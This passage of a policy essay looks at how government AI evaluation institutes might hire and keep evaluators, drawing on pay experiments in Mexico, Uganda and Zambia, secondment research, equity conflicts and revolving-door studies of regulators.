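Scores and performance are measured in standard deviations above the average applicant. If the top ten applicants all turn down offers, the institute loses 40 per cent of the benefit of its test. Even if it had spent months raising the test's validity from 0.24 to 0.40, its recruits would be no better than those it would have hired using the old test with no refusals.

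Murphy (1986), in *When Your Top Choice Turns You Down*, derived general formulas for this problem. He calculated that the standard methods, which assume that everyone accepts, could overstate the gain from testing by 30 to 80 per cent in realistic conditions. In the example, the overstatement is 25 per cent if half of the top twenty accept and 68 per cent if the top ten all refuse. Murphy found that the loss also occurs when employers use a test only for screening, so a pass mark does not avoid it.

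The table still leaves out part of the problem. A test with a validity of 0.40 misses most of what makes one evaluator better than another:

*performance = 0.40 × test score + 0.92 × everything the test misses*

Two candidates with the same exam score may differ greatly in abilities the exam doesn't measure. One may have spent three years finding errors in other people's experiments, and a company that has interviewed both candidates, or spoken to their former managers, may know this. The company will make the stronger candidate a better offer. The institute then hires the other one, and its records don't show the loss because the two scores were equal.

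The size of this effect depends on how closely outside offers follow the hidden part of performance. If ten of the top twenty accept and there is no connection, expected performance is 0.56. If the correlation between outside offers and the hidden part is 0.3, expected performance falls to about 0.34, so even a modest correlation lowers it more than the refusals themselves do. If companies could see the hidden part perfectly, it would fall to about −0.17, slightly below the average applicant, but this is unrealistic because much of the hidden part is luck or future effort that no employer can foresee.

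An institute can limit the damage by setting a minimum score for the list in advance. The minimum should be the lowest score at which a recruit would still be worth the supervision they need. If nobody who meets it accepts, the institute should leave the post empty.

### A pay experiment in Mexico

Better pay should reduce the number of refused job offers, but it also changes who applies. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013), in *Strengthening State Capabilities*, studied both effects in 2011, when Mexico's federal government was hiring 350 community development agents to work in some of its poorest municipalities. The government advertised the jobs in 106 places and randomly chose which wage to announce in each. It offered 5,000 pesos a month, then about $500, in 65 places and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

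A total of 2,254 people sat a three-hour examination that measured reasoning, personality and motivation for public service. Applicants at the higher wage scored 0.19 standard deviations higher on the reasoning test. They had earned about 820 pesos a month more in their previous jobs and were more likely to have work experience. Sites with the higher wage also had 26 per cent more applicants, though chance could explain that difference.

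The government then drew lots among eligible candidates to decide who would get an offer. Of those selected, 42.9 per cent took the job at the lower wage and 58 per cent at the higher wage. If an institute had these acceptance rates and refusals were unrelated to ability, it would have to go down its ranked list to about the 23rd candidate to fill ten posts at the lower wage, and to about the 17th at the higher wage. The higher wage would raise expected performance from 0.52 to 0.59, even if it attracted no better applicants.

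Most of the difference came from candidates whom the government could not reach. The higher wage reduced their share by 13.5 points, but it reduced outright refusals by only 1.7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The government usually tried to reach candidates three to four weeks after the examination. By then some had probably found other work or lost interest, and those expecting better pay had more reason to answer the telephone.

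Dal Bó and colleagues describe the decision with a simple rule. A candidate accepts if

*w + π ≥ v + ε*

where *w* is the government wage, *π* is the value the candidate places on public service, *v* is what the candidate's abilities normally earn elsewhere, and *ε* is good or bad luck with other offers. A higher *w* makes any given person more likely to accept. But it also attracts people with a higher *v*, who are more likely to refuse, so the acceptance rate could in theory go either way. In Mexico the first effect was stronger.

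The rule also implies that abler candidates will refuse more often unless they value public service more. The Mexican data only slightly support this. People with high scores on the reasoning test were about as likely to accept as others, although each extra year of schooling lowered acceptance by about two percentage points. On this evidence, refusals are more likely to be spread evenly down the list than to include everyone in the top ten. However, AI companies look for the skills that an evaluator's test would measure, so high scorers on that test are more likely to have a rival offer than high scorers in rural Mexico were.

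The size of the pay rise is another reason for caution. Only 14 per cent of the Mexican applicants had a job, and their average previous wage was 4,276 pesos, so the higher offer was more than most of them had been earning. A rise of a third at CAISI would take the ceiling from $195,000 to $260,000, which is still $120,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's range for an evaluations researcher. It might persuade candidates who were already hesitating, or those with offers from universities and ordinary software companies, but it would not match the offers top scorers are likely to have.

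### Does higher pay put off motivated people?

The Mexican experiment gives little support to the argument, sometimes made by governments, that low pay attracts people who care about the work. Applicants at the higher wage scored slightly higher on a standard questionnaire about motivation for public service. They were about 10 percentage points less likely to have done charity work in the past year, but no less likely to have volunteered, and they showed no clear difference in integrity. Dal Bó and colleagues did not measure how well the recruits later did their jobs.

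In Uganda, however, Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, ran an experiment that varied what applicants expected to earn as village health promoters, a job new to the area. Higher expected earnings attracted more applicants but made people think the job did less for the community, which discouraged those who most wanted to help others. These were also the people who stayed longest and performed best. Evaluation is a new job too, and outsiders may judge it by its pay. An institute can reduce that risk by explaining in its adverts what its tests have changed.

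Careful selection may remove much of the conflict between attracting talented people and attracting public-spirited ones. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) studied the recruitment of health workers in Zambia. Adverts that stressed career prospects attracted less public-spirited applicants on average, but the talented ones were as public-spirited as those who answered other adverts. The government hired from the talented group, and these recruits did better work. AI institutes currently pay so much less than industry that a moderate rise is unlikely to attract people who only want money.

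### Speed, contracts and interesting work

Making offers faster costs less than raising pay, and it would probably help, judging by the Mexican candidates who could not be reached. A ranked examination is slow because nobody can know who came tenth until the last script has been marked. An institute could avoid this delay by announcing in advance that anyone above a very high score will get an offer within days. In the earlier example, where the average mark was 60 and the tenth candidate scored about 73, a threshold of 80 would let the institute approach the best two or three people immediately. It would lose nothing by making these early offers, since those people would have come near the top of any list.

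Fixed terms limit how much pay a recruit gives up. An evaluator who takes $195,000 instead of $380,000 loses $370,000 in salary over two years but $1.85 million over ten, not counting shares. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has long appointed its programme managers for only a few years and attracts strong scientists. It also gives them large budgets and unusual freedom, so its success is weak evidence that short terms alone would attract such people. Fixed terms also have a drawback, because the institute keeps losing people just as they become experienced.

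In a secondment, the home employer keeps the employee's post open and often keeps paying the salary. America's National Science Foundation has for decades borrowed university scientists, known as rotators, to help decide which research to fund. *Learning by Seconding* (Kolympiris, Hoenen and Klein, 2019) found that the colleagues of returning rotators later won considerably more research money than similar scientists elsewhere, and attributed this to knowledge that the rotators brought home. Sharing knowledge of how to write a good proposal is harmless or even useful. But if an AI company lent an evaluator to an institute, the company could learn in the same way how to pass the institute's unpublished tests, so it is safer to borrow staff from universities, banks and security firms.

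The appeal of access to unreleased models is harder to assess, because there seem to be no studies of how much candidates value it. It should appeal most to academics, who normally have to wait for a public release. Staff at OpenAI or Anthropic already work with their own company's unreleased models, so they would be drawn more by the chance to compare several companies' systems. Access also depends on companies' cooperation, especially in the United States, where testing is voluntary. An institute that recruits people by promising access may be more reluctant to risk a dispute with a company.

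The evidence on research freedom is better. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 2004) compared the several job offers that individual biologists had received, which removes most differences in ability. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research offered lower salaries, so scientists accept less money in return for this freedom. Governments can offer it cheaply, but only if they keep their word. Reports that officials told CAISI to stop publishing results on frontier models therefore matter for recruitment as well as for public trust, because an evaluator who cannot publish gets less in return for giving up an industry salary.

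### Shares, future employers and cooling-off rules

An evaluator who came from an AI company might still own $5 million of its stock. A finding that moved the price by 2 per cent would then change that person's wealth by $100,000, more than half a year's pay at the federal ceiling. An institute could require recruits to sell, but they may not be able to. Fore reports that Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day of trading and another 35 per cent after the company's 2026 results, which leaves more than half for later. Until the recruit could sell the rest, an institute would have to keep that person away from Anthropic's models, and perhaps from its rivals' models, since a bad result for a competitor could raise the value of the shares.

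US federal officials who must sell assets to avoid a conflict of interest can obtain a certificate that lets them postpone the capital gains tax if they reinvest in permitted funds or government bonds. For someone with large gains on early shares, the postponement could be worth more than any pay rise the institute could offer.

Future jobs are a subtler problem, because an evaluator who hopes to work for a company might go easy on it or try to impress it. Research has found both. *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed lawyers at the American financial regulator who had worked on accounting cases. Those who later joined law firms that defend clients against the regulator had generally been tougher while in government, though there were signs of leniency in some groups of cases. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic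 and Wollmann, 2018) found the opposite among American patent examiners, who granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them and were also more generous to other likely employers. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

The difference probably lies in what the future employer wants. A law firm wants a lawyer who wins cases, and the cases that made the lawyer's reputation were not against that firm. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. Evaluators resemble both groups. Someone who found a serious weakness in a company's model would impress its safety team, and the adverts from OpenAI and Anthropic list that skill. But, as with patents, the company being tested is also the possible employer, and it has a product to sell. Leniency is therefore most likely in decisions that outsiders cannot see,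 such as whether to run another 20 attempts after a model has failed, or how strongly to word a warning.

Cooling-off rules make people wait before they take certain jobs. In the United States, a senior bank examiner who has had lasting responsibility for a particular bank cannot take paid work from it for a year after leaving government. A similar rule for evaluators could cover only the companies whose models they had recently tested. But at a small institute, one person may test models from every leading developer within a year, so even a narrow rule could bar them from working in most of the industry.

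Officials respond to restrictions on their later employment while they are still in government. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao studied an American rule that imposes such restrictions on federal employees paid above a certain level. They found unusually many salaries just below that level, which suggests that some officials had given up pay to avoid the restrictions.

An institute could make a waiting period easier to accept by paying people during it. If five evaluators left CAISI in a year, paying each the maximum federal salary for 12 months would cost about $976,000, nearly a tenth of the $10 million CAISI gets from Congress. A six-month period would halve the cost but give up some protection, though knowledge of particular tests loses much of its value in six months.
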